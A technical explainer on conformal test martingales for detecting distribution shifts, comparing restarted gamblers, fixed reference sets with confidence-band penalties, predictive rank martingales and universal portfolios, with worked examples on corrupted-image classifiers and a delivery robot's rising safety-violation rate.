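To reach the limit with conformal p-values, the gambler needs a multiplier equal to the likelihood ratio. In their 2024 analysis of the conformal CUSUM, Vovk and colleagues derive this betting function. For a shift from a mean of 0 to a mean of μ > 0, it takes three steps:

1. A cost z is exp(μz − μ²/2) times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one.
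2. Ranked among a large stock of old episodes, the cost z gets a p-value close to Φ(z), the share of the old distribution below z. The p-value therefore reveals the cost, as z = Φ⁻¹(p).
3. Substituting this into the likelihood ratio gives the multiplier exp(μΦ⁻¹(p) − μ²/2).

(Vovk and colleagues give unusual episodes low p-values, so their formula has 1 − p in place of p.)

For μ = 1.2, the multiplier is 7.9 at p = 0.99, 3.5 at p = 0.95 and 0.49 at p = 0.5. The gambler makes money only when p is above 0.73. After the change, log-wealth grows by an average of 0.72 per episode, the maximum possible. The straight-line bet with e = 2 would increase it by 0.41 per episode.

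Before the change, wealth under this bet has exactly the same probability distribution as the product of likelihood ratios computed by an operator who knows the distributions before and after the change. Vovk and colleagues note that the existing theory for setting CUSUM thresholds therefore also applies to the conformal version, even if the gambler has guessed the distributions wrongly. A wrong guess slows detection but does not cause extra false alarms.

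Their result on speed is weaker. For yes/no data, they prove that conformal wealth stays moderately close to the ideal product for on the order of √T episodes after a changepoint at episode T. The bound is loose. If the violation rate rises from 50% to 60% after 10,000 episodes, the 95% confidence bound allows conformal log-wealth to fall 5.5 behind the log of the ideal product over the next 100 episodes, although the latter gains only 2.0 on average.

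### What the quiet period costs

The bet that adds 0.72 to log-wealth per episode after the change subtracts the same amount per episode before it. After 1,000 episodes without a change, wealth is typically around 10^−313. Recovering would take another 1,000 episodes at the full rate of growth, but growth slows as new episodes contaminate the reference set. By a rough calculation, wealth stops growing after about 700 new episodes, when only a quarter of the lost log-wealth has been regained.

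Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove for one example that the delay is at least proportional to T, the number of episodes before the change. The scores are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and lean towards 1 after it, and the gambler uses the best bet for this change, exp(p − 1/2 − κ) with κ = 0.041. Before the change, log-wealth falls by about κ per episode. Afterwards, it can rise by at most 1/2 − κ = 0.459 per episode, even if every p-value is 1. The gambler therefore needs at least 0.041T/0.459, or about 0.09T, episodes to recover, which is about 900 when T = 10,000. The true delay is far longer, because log-wealth grows by at most 0.041 per episode on average.

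Hedging does not necessarily shorten the delay. If the gambler splits the money between a bet on high p-values and a smaller bet on low ones, both lose during the quiet period, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay is still at least proportional to T. A mixture that includes arbitrarily small stakes does better, because tiny bets lose very little. They show that, under suitable conditions, its delay grows little faster than √(T ln T). The delay can still be long, since √(T ln T) is about 3,700 for a million quiet episodes.

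An earlier remedy was to stop betting when there is no evidence of a change. *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales* (Eliades and Papadopoulos, 2021) describes it with two players. The first bets on every p-value. The second copies the bet only if the first player's wealth has risen by more than a set factor from its lowest point within a recent window. Otherwise the second player's wealth stays the same. The rule uses only past p-values, so the game stays fair. In previous work, Eliades and Papadopoulos had stopped wealth from falling below a small minimum, which made the test invalid.

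The cautious player loses money more slowly, but chance rises in the first player's wealth still trigger bets before the change. If the underlying bet is fixed, these losses still grow in proportion to the time before the change. The cautious player also misses the first part of every rise that a real change causes.

### When the wrong bet holds the money

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts measure the martingale's growth from every earlier starting time, so with a single fixed bet, losses before the change don't delay detection. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas nevertheless give two examples in which the change comes after about √γ episodes and both rules have a delay of at least order √γ, where γ is the guaranteed average run length.

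In one example, the multiplier is p + 1/2, a bet on high p-values, but the change moves the p-values towards the middle without changing their mean of 1/2. This bet loses money both before and after the change, so it would be slow to detect the change under any alarm rule. The example shows the risk of relying on one bet and isn't evidence against CUSUM.

The other example shows a weakness of CUSUM with hedged bets. The gambler again divides the money between a bet on high p-values and a smaller bet on low ones. The smaller bet loses less while nothing changes, so after 1,000 episodes without a change, the bet on high p-values typically holds only about 4 × 10^−14 of the remaining money. If costs then rise, the bet on high p-values is the right one, but it needs over 300 episodes to regain half of the total. CUSUM doesn't correct this imbalance because it only compares current total wealth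 with earlier total wealth.

The Simple Jumper largely avoids this problem. Before every episode, it redistributes 1% of its money equally among its three bets. Each bet therefore has at least a third of 1% of the total, and the right one never has to grow more than about 300-fold to catch up. The composite of Hallberg Szabadváry is more prone to the problem because its five versions don't share money, and the one that never bets holds almost all of it after a long period without change.

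### A new gambler at every episode

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas solve both problems by starting a new gambler before every episode:

1. Before episode k, a new gambler receives an amount w_k, the weight, and divides it among the available bets in fixed proportions.
2. From then on, this gambler bets on every p-value, and nobody adds or removes money.
3. After each episode, the operator adds up the wealth of all the gamblers and raises an alarm if the total reaches the threshold. (A variant uses the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total.)

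If the change comes after episode T, the gambler who starts at T + 1 has no losses to recover and still has the money divided among the bets in the fixed proportions. The method also needs little computation if the set of bets is finite, because the operator keeps only one running total per bet. At episode t, the operator updates each total to g × (old total + w_t), where g is that bet's newest multiplier. The overall total is the average of these totals, weighted by the fixed proportions.

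The weights determine which false-alarm guarantee the operator gets. If the weights sum to at most 1, the money in play plus the money set aside for future gamblers is a fair game that starts with at most one unit. Ville's inequality then implies that a threshold of 1/α keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α. If every weight is 1, the game is the investor's game behind the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, and a threshold of γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ.

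With unit weights, the new gambler's capital has to grow γ-fold, which takes about ln γ/KL episodes. For a shift of 1.2 and an average run length of a million, this is about 19 episodes, however late the change comes.

When the weights add up to 1, gamblers who start late get very little capital. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use weights proportional to 1/k^1.1 in their simulations, so a gambler who starts after 10,000 episodes gets about 1/266,000 of the starting capital and has to multiply it 26.6 million-fold to reach a threshold of 100. With the best bet for a shift of 1.2, this takes about 24 episodes. It takes 17 if the change comes after 100 episodes, and 31 if it comes after a million (all three figures ignore contamination). The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it less than doubles when that time is 10,000 times as long.

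Under their theory, a better choice of weights is 1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. These weights also add up to 1, and they reduce the leading term of the delay from 1.1 × ln T/KL to ln T/KL. But they help only when the change comes extremely late, because the simpler weights give late gamblers more money until k reaches about 10^25. The simpler weights are therefore better for any real stream, though only by about two episodes in the example above.

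The full method also estimates which ranks have become more common. It divides the stream into short blocks, draws a histogram of the p-values in each block, and reorders the ranks in the next block so that ranks common in the histogram count as high. The gamblers then need to bet only on high p-values, whatever the change looks like. This reordering lets Bhattacharyya and Ramdas promise the best possible delay without knowing either distribution. However, in the version that controls the false-alarm probability, their formula gives the histogram only one bar until about episode 10^111, which leaves the ranks in their original order. On any stream an operator could run, the method as published therefore only bets on high p-values, which is adequate for rising costs but not for a change that makes high p-values less common.

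### Why the delay must grow with ln T

Even with a better test, the detection delay would still grow with ln T if the probability of ever raising a false alarm had to stay below α. Suppose a test with α = 1% must detect a shift of 1.2 within ten episodes, wherever the shift occurs in a stream of a million episodes. Divide the stream into 100,000 blocks of ten. The first false alarm can fall in only one block, so the blocks' probabilities of containing it add up to at most 1%, and for at least one block that probability is one in ten million or less.

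If the change comes just before that block, ten episodes with a KL divergence of 0.72 each typically make the observed costs e^7.2, or about 1,300, times as likely as they would have been without the change. Multiplied by that factor, a false-alarm probability of one in ten million is still only 0.013%. The factor varies by chance and is sometimes much larger, but even the best possible test would raise an alarm in the block only about 8% of the time. An alarm is likely only if the block is long enough for e^(KL × length) to offset the false-alarm probability, which requires a length of about (ln T)/KL.

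This argument covers tests that know both distributions, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use it to prove that their method is asymptotically optimal. As the changepoint gets later for a fixed pair of distributions, no test with a bounded false-alarm probability can reliably beat ln T/KL by a constant factor. The result leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln T, and these are large in practice. In the example with 10,000 quiet episodes, ln T/KL is 13 episodes, about half the estimated delay of 24.

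A limit on the average run length permits false alarms at a steady rate, so late blocks don't need a lower false alarm probability than early ones, and the delay need not grow with T. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that ln γ/KL is the best possible delay under this limit, again to leading order. They assume that the changepoint is much larger than ln γ but much smaller than γ, and that the probability of a false alarm within the first m episodes is at most m/γ. Without that last condition, a test could achieve short delays by raising frequent early alarms.

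### The simulations

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas drew observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and raised the mean to 1.2 after the changepoint T. They simulated 50 streams for each value of T and stopped each stream at episode 6T, recording a delay of 5T if no alarm had occurred. Both methods allowed a 5% probability of a false alarm and used the same bet, which is 0.15(1 − p)^−0.85 when costly episodes have high p-values. The restarted method used the richest gambler's wealth and weights proportional to 1/k^1.1, without the learned histogram.

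| Changepoint T | Ordinary test: streams detected | Restarted: streams detected | Restarted: median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | 1,250 (the cap) |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas report that their method was up to about 350 times faster. The ordinary test raised no alarm before the cap in any of these settings, so that figure depends on where they set the cap, and a higher cap would have made it larger.

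The choice of bet also exaggerates the gap. While nothing changes, this bet loses about 65% of the gambler's wealth per episode, so typical wealth is around 10^−114 after 250 episodes. The Simple Jumper loses only 0.4% per observation. At that rate, the ordinary test's losses stay smaller than the handicap from the restart weights for about the first 2,800 episodes without a change. An operator who uses the Simple Jumper and expects a change within the first 2,000 episodes would therefore gain nothing by restarting with these weights, but restarting would make a very large difference if the change came after 100,000 episodes.

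The restarted method's delays could also be shorter, because after the change the simulated bet's log-wealth grows by about 0.28 per episode, while the maximum is 0.72.

The restarted method did worst on early changes. With T = 250, it missed the change in 72% of the streams, because the new episodes soon made up much of the reference set. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, since the operator will never have more than 250 old episodes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove more generally that, for any fixed changepoint, a test that works for all distributions and has a bounded false-alarm probability can't be certain of detecting every change. A long quiet period therefore also has the advantage of giving the operator a better record of normal costs.

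In 1,000 simulated streams of 2,000 observations without a change, the ordinary test raised a false alarm in 0.3% and the restarted test in 0.1%, both well below the 5% limit. One reason the restarted test raised so few false alarms is that 44% of its starting capital is reserved for martingales that start after episode 2,000.

A second set of simulations compared the methods at a guaranteed average run length of 10,000, with five betting options, including not betting. Giving each new gambler an equal division of the money again led to shorter detection delays than CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, and the advantage grew as the change came later.

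### A policy that keeps learning

The delay results assume that episodes are independent and that costs follow one fixed distribution up to the changepoint and another afterwards. A policy that learns after every episode violates both assumptions. Its costs may drift, and then there is no single changepoint or KL divergence to use in ln T/KL. Similar costs can also cluster, for example if a crash makes the policy cautious for a while. Log-wealth may then not grow steadily, and the delay can be much longer than ln T/KL predicts. The false-alarm guarantees don't need these assumptions, since they only apply while the costs are exchangeable.

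A policy that updates in batches and stays frozen in between fits the theory better, and its operator can use the update schedule to shorten the detection delay. The weights may be any numbers fixed in advance, so the operator can choose to start new gamblers only at scheduled updates. With 50 planned updates and a weight of 1/50 for each, a gambler's capital has to grow 5,000-fold to reach a threshold of 100. For a shift of 1.2, this takes about 12 episodes, compared with 24 when a new gambler starts at every episode and the change comes after 10,000 quiet episodes. Detection will be slower if the costs change between updates for some other reason, such as new traffic near the robot's route. The starting times also must not depend on the raw costs, so if a crash triggers an extra update, no new gambler may start then.

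## An image classifier: ranking against a fixed reference set

Restarting the bets limits how much a long quiet period delays the alarm, but every episode after the change still joins and contaminates the reference set, making the next one look less unusual. Several recent methods therefore rank new scores only against episodes from before monitoring began. Their main test case is an image classifier that receives clean photographs and then corrupted ones. The classifier doesn't learn during the experiment, but contamination affects any test with a growing reference set.

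### How the new distribution becomes normal

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an update raises their mean by 1. Against old scores alone, the new ones have an average p-value of 0.76. Against n old and m new scores, the average is

1/2 + 0.26 × n/(n + m)

With 400 old scores, this gives 0.63 after 400 new episodes and 0.54 after 2,000. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) simulates this case with 100 reference scores, 300 unshifted episodes and 2,000 shifted ones. The p-values jumped at the change and then fell back towards 1/2.

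The gambler's gains shrink faster than the p-values' departure from uniformity. For a small shift, the best possible growth in log-wealth is proportional to the square of that departure, so the m-th new episode adds only about KL × (n/(n + m))². Over an endless stream, these gains add up to about n × KL, with half coming from the first n new episodes.

### A cap that waiting cannot raise

The evidence has an exact upper limit for shifts of any size. We can derive it by comparing a stream of n old episodes followed by m new ones with a stream in which all n + m episodes come from the new distribution.

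1. Nothing changes in the all-new stream, so the gambler's average wealth there is 1.
2. If average wealth is at most 1 on one stream, average log-wealth on another stream can't exceed the KL divergence between the two.
3. The two streams differ only in their first n episodes. Each of these contributes KL(old, new), the divergence of the old distribution from the new one, and the m later episodes contribute nothing.

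Expected log-wealth is therefore at most n × KL(old, new), however large m is. A gambler who knows both distributions approaches this bound as m grows, because ranking the old scores among more new ones locates them more precisely in the new distribution.

For a normal shift of μ, KL(old, new) is again μ²/2. With a shift of 0.2, average log-wealth can therefore reach ln 100 only if at least 230 episodes came before the change. If costs rise by half a standard deviation after 20 episodes, average log-wealth is capped at 2.5, a wealth of about 12. If a shift of 1.2 comes after 10,000 episodes without a change, the cap is 7,200 and has no practical effect.

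Some runs will do better than the average, so a low cap doesn't rule out an alarm. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, limit the probability of detection itself. If a test keeps its false-alarm probability at or below α for every distribution, it detects a normal shift of μ with a probability of at most

Φ(√n × μ − z)

where Φ is the share of the standard normal distribution below a value, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. With α = 1% and a shift of 0.2, the limit is 37% for 100 old episodes and 76% for 230, even if monitoring never ends.

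Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's impossibility result for a fixed changepoint relies on the same comparison. They show that for any old distribution, the alarm goes off hardly more often after some changes than it does with no change, because the new distribution can be so close to the old one that the two are hard to tell apart from the first T episodes.

### Why freezing the reference set is not enough

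Ranking every new score against the same n old ones keeps the p-values high after a change, but it also makes the bets unfair when nothing has changed.

With a reference set of three scores, the probability that the next four scores all exceed them is 1/35 if nothing has changed, because the three old and four new scores can be arranged in 35 equally likely ways and only one puts all the new scores on top. A gambler who treats the four ranks as independent would calculate (1/4)⁴, or 1/256, and so overstate the evidence about sevenfold. The ranks aren't independent because a first score above all three suggests that the reference scores happen to be low, which makes it more likely that the next score will exceed them too.

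A larger reference set has the same problem. With 100 reference scores, the long-run average of the new p-values differs from 1/2 by chance, typically by about 0.029. If the reference episodes were slightly too mild, the average might be 0.529. A gambler who bets the right stake would then gain 0.005 in log-wealth per episode and reach a wealth of 100 after about 920 episodes, even though nothing had changed. More reference scores slow this growth but don't stop it. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, this naive test exceeded its 5% limit on false alarms even with large reference sets.

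### Charging for the error in the reference set

Shaer and colleagues make the gambler pay for the uncertainty in the reference set. Let p be the share of reference scores at or below the new one. Their multiplier is, up to a scaling constant,

1 + e(p − 1/2) − |e|b

where b is the width of a confidence band. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of reference scores below any value is within b of the true share, for all values at once. A standard inequality gives b = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.039 for 1,000 reference scores and δ = 10%, and 0.12 for 100.

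When nothing has changed, p-values computed from the true shares would average exactly 1/2, and if the band holds, the measured p-values average between 1/2 − b and 1/2 + b. Errors in the reference set can therefore gain the gambler at most |e|b per bet on average, and the penalty cancels this gain. The game is then fair or unfavourable to the gambler, so Ville's inequality applies.

This guarantee holds only for reference sets that satisfy the band. The total false-alarm probability is at most

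α + (1 − α)δ

With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the bound on the false alarm probability is 14.5%. Kuang and Xia object that the test therefore doesn't guarantee its nominal level of 5%. An operator can lower the bound by choosing a smaller α and δ, but this raises the threshold and widens the band. In practice, false alarms seem to be much rarer than the bound allows. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) ran the test on 1,100 streams of 4,500 rounds without a change, using reference sets of 10 to 5,000 scores, and it raised three false alarms.

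Accepting δ also lets the gambler's wealth grow past the cap, which applies only to tests that are fair on average over all reference sets. With 1,000 reference scores and an immediate shift of 1, the cap on average log-wealth is 500. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, median log-wealth after 4,500 shifted rounds was 172 with a growing reference set and 748 with the penalised test, which is called the conditional martingale. δ can't be set to zero. Kuang and Xia prove that a test with a false-alarm probability of at most α for every reference set and every distribution can't detect any change with a probability above α, because any given reference set could have come from a distribution almost identical to the new one.

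The penalty makes small shifts undetectable in a different way. A shift of 0.2 raises the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.556. With δ = 10%, the band is narrower than that 0.056 increase only if there are at least 475 reference scores. With fewer scores, every bet loses money on average even after the change. If the average p-value rises by more than the band's width, Shaer and colleagues prove that the test will certainly detect the change. They also bound the expected delay when the change occurs at the first monitored episode.

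The proof also assumes that no two scores are equal. For yes/no costs, an operator can break ties by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to every cost in both the reference set and the stream.

### Predicting the next rank

Kuang and Xia avoid the penalty by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on one another. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the t-th new score falls into a given gap with probability

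(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t)

The formula holds for every distribution. The true probabilities of the gaps are unknown, but before monitoring starts, all combinations that add up to 1 are equally likely. Each new score then raises the probability that the next one lands in the same gap. In the example with three reference scores, the top gap has probabilities 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7 in turn, and their product is the correct 1/35.

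The gambler bets on the difference between the observed p and its average under this formula. This bet is exactly fair, so the false-alarm probability is at most α with no δ added. Kuang and Xia call the resulting wealth process a predictive rank martingale.

The cap still applies, though. After a change, the new scores fall into certain gaps, and the formula gives those gaps a higher probability. The average advantage of a bet therefore shrinks by the factor (n + 1)/(n + t), just as it does when new scores join a growing reference set. Quiet episodes before the change also slow detection, since Kuang and Xia's bound on the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of quiet episodes.

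The method is most useful when reference data are scarce. Kuang and Xia tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions. The score was the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. All monitored images were corrupted from the start. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect the change in 80% of 150 trials.

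| Reference images | Growing reference set | Conditional martingale | Predictive rank martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | not within 5,000 | 28 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

With 1,000 reference scores and normal shifts, the predictive rank martingale had a smaller advantage, needing 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale. A robot that has completed only 30 episodes under its current policy is much closer to the situation in the table than to this one.

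Kuang and Xia also bet on the distance of p from 1/2, to catch changes in spread. When the standard deviation of normal scores rose from 1 to 1.5, this bet detected nearly every change within 1,000 observations, while the tests that bet only on the mean detected almost none.

### Cash, up and down

Shaer and colleagues set the conditional martingale's stake e with an algorithm that adjusts it after every p-value. They place no bet when e is small, so that the martingale doesn't lose value during quiet periods. The operator must choose several settings for this rule, and the best values depend on how long the quiet period lasts.

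Liu and colleagues turn the choice of stake into an investment problem with three assets. Let K = 1/(1/2 + b), the largest stake that keeps the multiplier from going below zero. In each round,

- cash keeps its value;
- money in the up asset is multiplied by 1 + K(p − 1/2 − b);
- money in the down asset is multiplied by 1 + K(1/2 − p − b).

Every stake divides the money among these assets in a particular way. With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 10%, K is 1.86, so a stake of e = 0.93 puts half the money in cash and half in the up asset.

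They choose the division with the universal portfolio, which the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1991. It spreads the money over all possible divisions and lets each portion grow or shrink separately, so most of the money ends up in the successful divisions. Whatever the p-values are, its wealth after m rounds is at least 1/(2m + 1) of what the best fixed division would have earned, or 1/101 after 50 rounds.

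Liu and colleagues start a new universal portfolio in every round with a share of the initial unit, so a late change reduces log-wealth by only about ln T. If the combined portfolio holds 30% in the up asset and 10% in the down asset, the test bets only the 20% difference, and the penalty applies to 20% instead of 40%. This made the alarm come a median of three rounds earlier.

They prove that the expected delay grows only with ln T if the new distribution is fixed and its average p-value clears the band. The constants in the theorem are far too large for planning. For a shift of 1 after 4,000 quiet rounds, with 1,000 reference scores, the bound is nearly 16,000 rounds, while the median delay in simulation was 54. Computing the portfolio exactly also takes too much memory on long streams. Even their faster algorithm is limited to about 20,000 rounds on a machine with 32 gigabytes. An operator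 could use a few fixed divisions instead and keep the false-alarm guarantee, but the delay theorem would no longer apply as stated.

### Sudden changes after a quiet period

The synthetic experiments used 1,000 reference scores, α = 5%, δ = 10% and 100 runs per setting. The table gives median delays in rounds.

| Shift | Quiet rounds | Growing reference set | Conditional martingale | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
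| 1 | 0 | 31 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 600 | 84 | 73 | 48 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 227 | 216 | 54 |
| 2 | 0 | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 600 | 51 | 43 | 26 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 141 | 122 | 30 |

The conditional martingale and the portfolio detect the change about equally fast without a quiet period, but the portfolio is four times faster after 4,000 quiet rounds. The older rule is slow because each new p-value changes the stake less as the number of processed rounds grows. By a rough calculation, after 4,000 quiet rounds it needs about 70 rounds with a shift of 1 before the stake is large enough for the first bet. Past losses don't explain the gap, because the median log-wealth of every method was between −1 and 0 at the change.

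For the image experiment, Liu and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ordinary photographs, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. A pretrained classifier processed up to 8,000 clean images and then images with one type of corruption at the highest severity. The score was again the entropy of its predictions, so monitoring didn't require correct labels. With 15 corruptions and 10 random orderings, there were 150 runs per setting. After 8,000 clean images, the median delays were:

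| Reference images | Growing reference set | Conditional martingale | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250.5 | 388 | 114.5 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 244.5 | 50.5 |
| 4,000 | 229 | 229 | 43.5 |

With 1,000 reference images, the portfolio needed about 51 images to detect the change and the conditional martingale 245. Within 100 corrupted images, the portfolio had detected 82% of the changes and the other two methods none. The older rule was faster only when few clean images came before the corruption. With 125 clean images, its median delay was 28 images, against 33 for the portfolio.

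Contamination explains little of the delay in this experiment. When the growing-set test raised its alarm, corrupted images made up less than 3% of its reference set. Freezing the set reduced the median delay only from 264 to 244.5, while changing the betting rule reduced it to 50.5. An operator whose policy has run unchanged for thousands of episodes would therefore gain more from better bets than from a fixed reference set.

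A growing set can even be the better choice when the initial reference set is small. With 100 reference images, the portfolio failed to detect 8% of the changes within 2,000 corrupted images, while the growing-set test detected all of them. For digital artefacts, the hardest group, the median delay was 1,064.5 images for the portfolio and 383.5 for the growing-set test. The portfolio's band was 0.14 wide, which is more than some corruptions moved the average p-value. The growing set had added 8,000 clean images and incurred no penalty.

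### Gradual drift

A policy that learns a little after every episode is more likely to shift its costs slowly than all at once. Liu and colleagues simulated this with 2,000 reference scores and a mean that rose by a constant amount per round once the quiet period was over. Median delays were:

| Rise per round | Quiet rounds | Growing reference set | Conditional martingale | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
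| 0.015 | 0 | 67 | 64 | 65 |
| 0.015 | 4,000 | 197 | 179 | 88 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 47 | 43 | 41 |
| 0.03 | 4,000 | 161 | 142 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 38 | 33 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 146 | 126 | 47 |

After a long quiet period, the portfolio is again the fastest to detect the drift, 2.0 to 2.7 times as fast as the conditional martingale. Its advantage is smaller than for sudden changes because the drift takes time to become large enough for any method to detect.

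Under drift, a longer delay also means that the mean has shifted further by the time of the alarm. At a drift of 0.015 standard deviations per round, the mean has risen by 1.3 standard deviations when the portfolio raises its alarm after 88 rounds, and by 2.7 when the conditional martingale raises its alarm after 179. If these scores were safety costs, about 16 episodes would have exceeded the old 95% bound by the portfolio's alarm, and about 73 by the conditional martingale's.

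The delay theorem doesn't cover these results, because it compares the portfolio with the best constant stake against one fixed new distribution, and under drift the distribution changes every round. A constant stake is also a poor benchmark under drift. With a rise of 0.015 and no quiet period, the constant stake that earned the most over the whole stream had a median delay of 76 rounds, longer than the portfolio's 65, because it was too large for the small shifts at the beginning. The universal portfolio raises its stake as the evidence grows, which suits drift, but nobody has proved an upper bound on its detection delay in this setting.

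Contamination is less of a problem while the drift continues, since each new score tends to exceed the recent ones as well as the old ones. If the policy stops learning and its scores settle at a higher level, they gradually stop looking unusual against a growing reference set. A fixed set still compares them with the old scores, but it can detect only shifts large enough to overcome the penalty. With 2,000 reference scores and δ = 10%, the mean must rise by about 0.1 standard deviations before a bet on rising scores gains money on average. A policy that drifts by 0.001 standard deviations per episode needs about 100 episodes to reach that point, and a total drift of less than 0.1 will probably never raise the alarm.

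## A delivery robot: calculated delays for rising violation rates

An image classifier's uncertainty can take many values, but robot operators often record only whether an episode broke a safety limit. Such violations are rare, so each episode carries little evidence and detection takes longer. In an invented example, a delivery robot comes too close to a pedestrian in 5% of its episodes, and a policy update then raises that rate to 10% or 20%.

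The delays calculated for this robot are leading-order values for the best possible bet, which requires knowing both rates. An operator who has to guess the new rate will wait longer.

### The best bet on a yes/no cost

With ties broken at random, a violation gets a p-value in the top 5% and a safe episode gets one below 0.95. The best multiplier is again the likelihood ratio, as Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, shows for yes/no data. For a rise to 10%, it is

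- 0.10/0.05 = 2 after a violation
- 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 after a safe episode

Each episode at the new rate adds 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207 to log-wealth on average. The alarm goes off when wealth reaches 100, which means log-wealth must reach ln 100 = 4.6. This takes about 223 episodes. If the rate rises to 20% instead, the multipliers are 4 and 0.842, log-wealth grows by an average of 0.140 per episode, and the alarm goes off after about 33 episodes.

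During the 223 episodes, the robot commits about 22 violations instead of 11. The larger rise leads to only 5 extra violations because the operator detects it much sooner. Small rises lead to more extra violations before the alarm. For example, a rise to 6% would take about 4,640 episodes to detect and cause 46 extra violations.

These delays are averages, and individual runs vary widely. For the rise to 10%, the standard deviation is about 160 episodes. The calculated average is also slightly too low, because overshooting the threshold adds as many as 34 episodes.

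The shape of the bet matters more for yes/no costs than for graded ones. The best straight-line bet would need about 1,330 episodes to detect the rise to 10%, which is six times as long. It is slower because it also varies the multiplier among safe episodes, where random tie-breaking carries no information. Using the Simple Jumper's bet with e = 1 would lose about 2% of the money per episode.

Vovk tested a method that doesn't require knowing the rates. Its money starts in an account that never bets. After every observation, 0.1% of what remains there is split among 9,801 betting accounts, one for each pair of old and new rates in whole percentages. In a simulation where the rate rose from 10% to 40% after 5,000 of 10,000 observations, this method ended with a wealth of about 10^195, compared with 10^256 for the best conformal bet. Both would have raised an alarm long before the end, but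 a rise this large is easy to detect with this many observations.

### When the update comes late

Suppose the robot completes 1,000 episodes before the update, and a new gambler starts before every episode. If each of the first 1,000 or so gamblers receives about a thousandth of the money, the one who starts at the update has to multiply its share 100,000-fold. This takes about 557 episodes if the violation rate rises to 10% and 82 if it rises to 20%. The weights that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas used in their simulations give this gambler about 1/21,000 of the money, which raises the delays to 705 and 104 episodes.

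Contamination lengthens the delays further. After 1,000 old episodes and m new ones at a violation rate of 10%, the reference set has a violation rate of (50 + 0.1m)/(1,000 + m), and even the best bet can gain only from the difference between this rate and 10%. The table shows the delays with and without contamination, and the extra violations in brackets.

| New gamblers start | Growth needed | Rise to 10%: known old rate | Rise to 10%: growing reference set | Rise to 20%: known old rate | Rise to 20%: growing reference set |
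|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at this update | 100 | 223 (11) | 311 (16) | 33 (5) | 35 (5) |
| At 50 scheduled updates | 5,000 | 412 (21) | 850 (43) | 61 (9) | 68 (10) |
| Before every episode | 100,000 | 557 (28) | 1,830 (91) | 82 (12) | 95 (14) |

Contamination hardly changes the delay when the violation rate rises to 20%. When the rate rises to 10%, contamination more than triples the delay if a new gambler starts before every episode, because the new episodes outnumber the old ones before the alarm. Starting gamblers only at scheduled updates cuts that longer delay by more than half.

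### When the old record is short

With a growing reference set, if the violation rate rises to 10%, average log-wealth is capped at 0.0167 times the number of episodes the robot completed before the update. For 200 such episodes, the cap is 3.3, which corresponds to a wealth of about 28. The alarm threshold is a log-wealth of 4.6, and raising the cap to that level takes about 276 episodes before the update. If the rate rises to 20%, about 50 are enough.

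A fixed reference set with a confidence band can miss small rises in the violation rate. A rise in the rate moves the average p-value by half as much, so the rise to 10% moves it by 0.025. With 1,000 reference episodes and 95% confidence, the band is 0.043 wide, so the method cannot detect this rise except by luck. It would need about 2,950 reference episodes to begin to accumulate evidence of the rise. For the rise to 20%, which moves the average p-value by 0.075, 330 reference episodes are enough.

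The band is wider than necessary here because it has to hold for every possible cost threshold at once, while a yes/no cost has only one. An operator can instead compute an upper confidence bound on the old violation rate, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* does for a fixed sample of old data. If 50 of 1,000 old episodes were violations, an exact 95% bound is about 6.3%. A bet that the new rate is above 6.3% then takes about 463 episodes to detect the rise to 10%. The total false-alarm probability is at most 6%, with 5% from the bound and 1% from the bet.

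### A rate that climbs slowly

Suppose the policy learns a little after every episode, and its violation rate climbs evenly from 5% to 10% over 1,000 episodes. The early episodes provide almost no evidence of a change because the rate is still so close to 5%. If the old rate is known, the best betting strategy takes about 850 episodes to reach a wealth of 100, and by then the rate is above 9%. This delay is nearly four times as long as the delay for a sudden rise. But the robot commits only about 18 extra violations, compared with 11 for the sudden rise, because the rate is still low for most of the delay.

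The best bet in this case starts small and grows with the violation rate. If an operator used the multipliers 2 and 0.947 from the start, the martingale would tend to shrink until the rate passed 7.2%, at about episode 450. The alarm would come after about 1,130 episodes and 31 extra violations.

### Measuring distance instead of counting violations

The operator could record how close the robot came to a pedestrian, not just whether it came too close. Suppose the closest distance in each episode follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a distance below the limit is a violation. The violation rate then rises from 5% to 10% if the mean distance falls by 3.6 cm, and to 20% if it falls by 8.0 cm. The score is the negative of the distance, so a closer approach gets a higher score.

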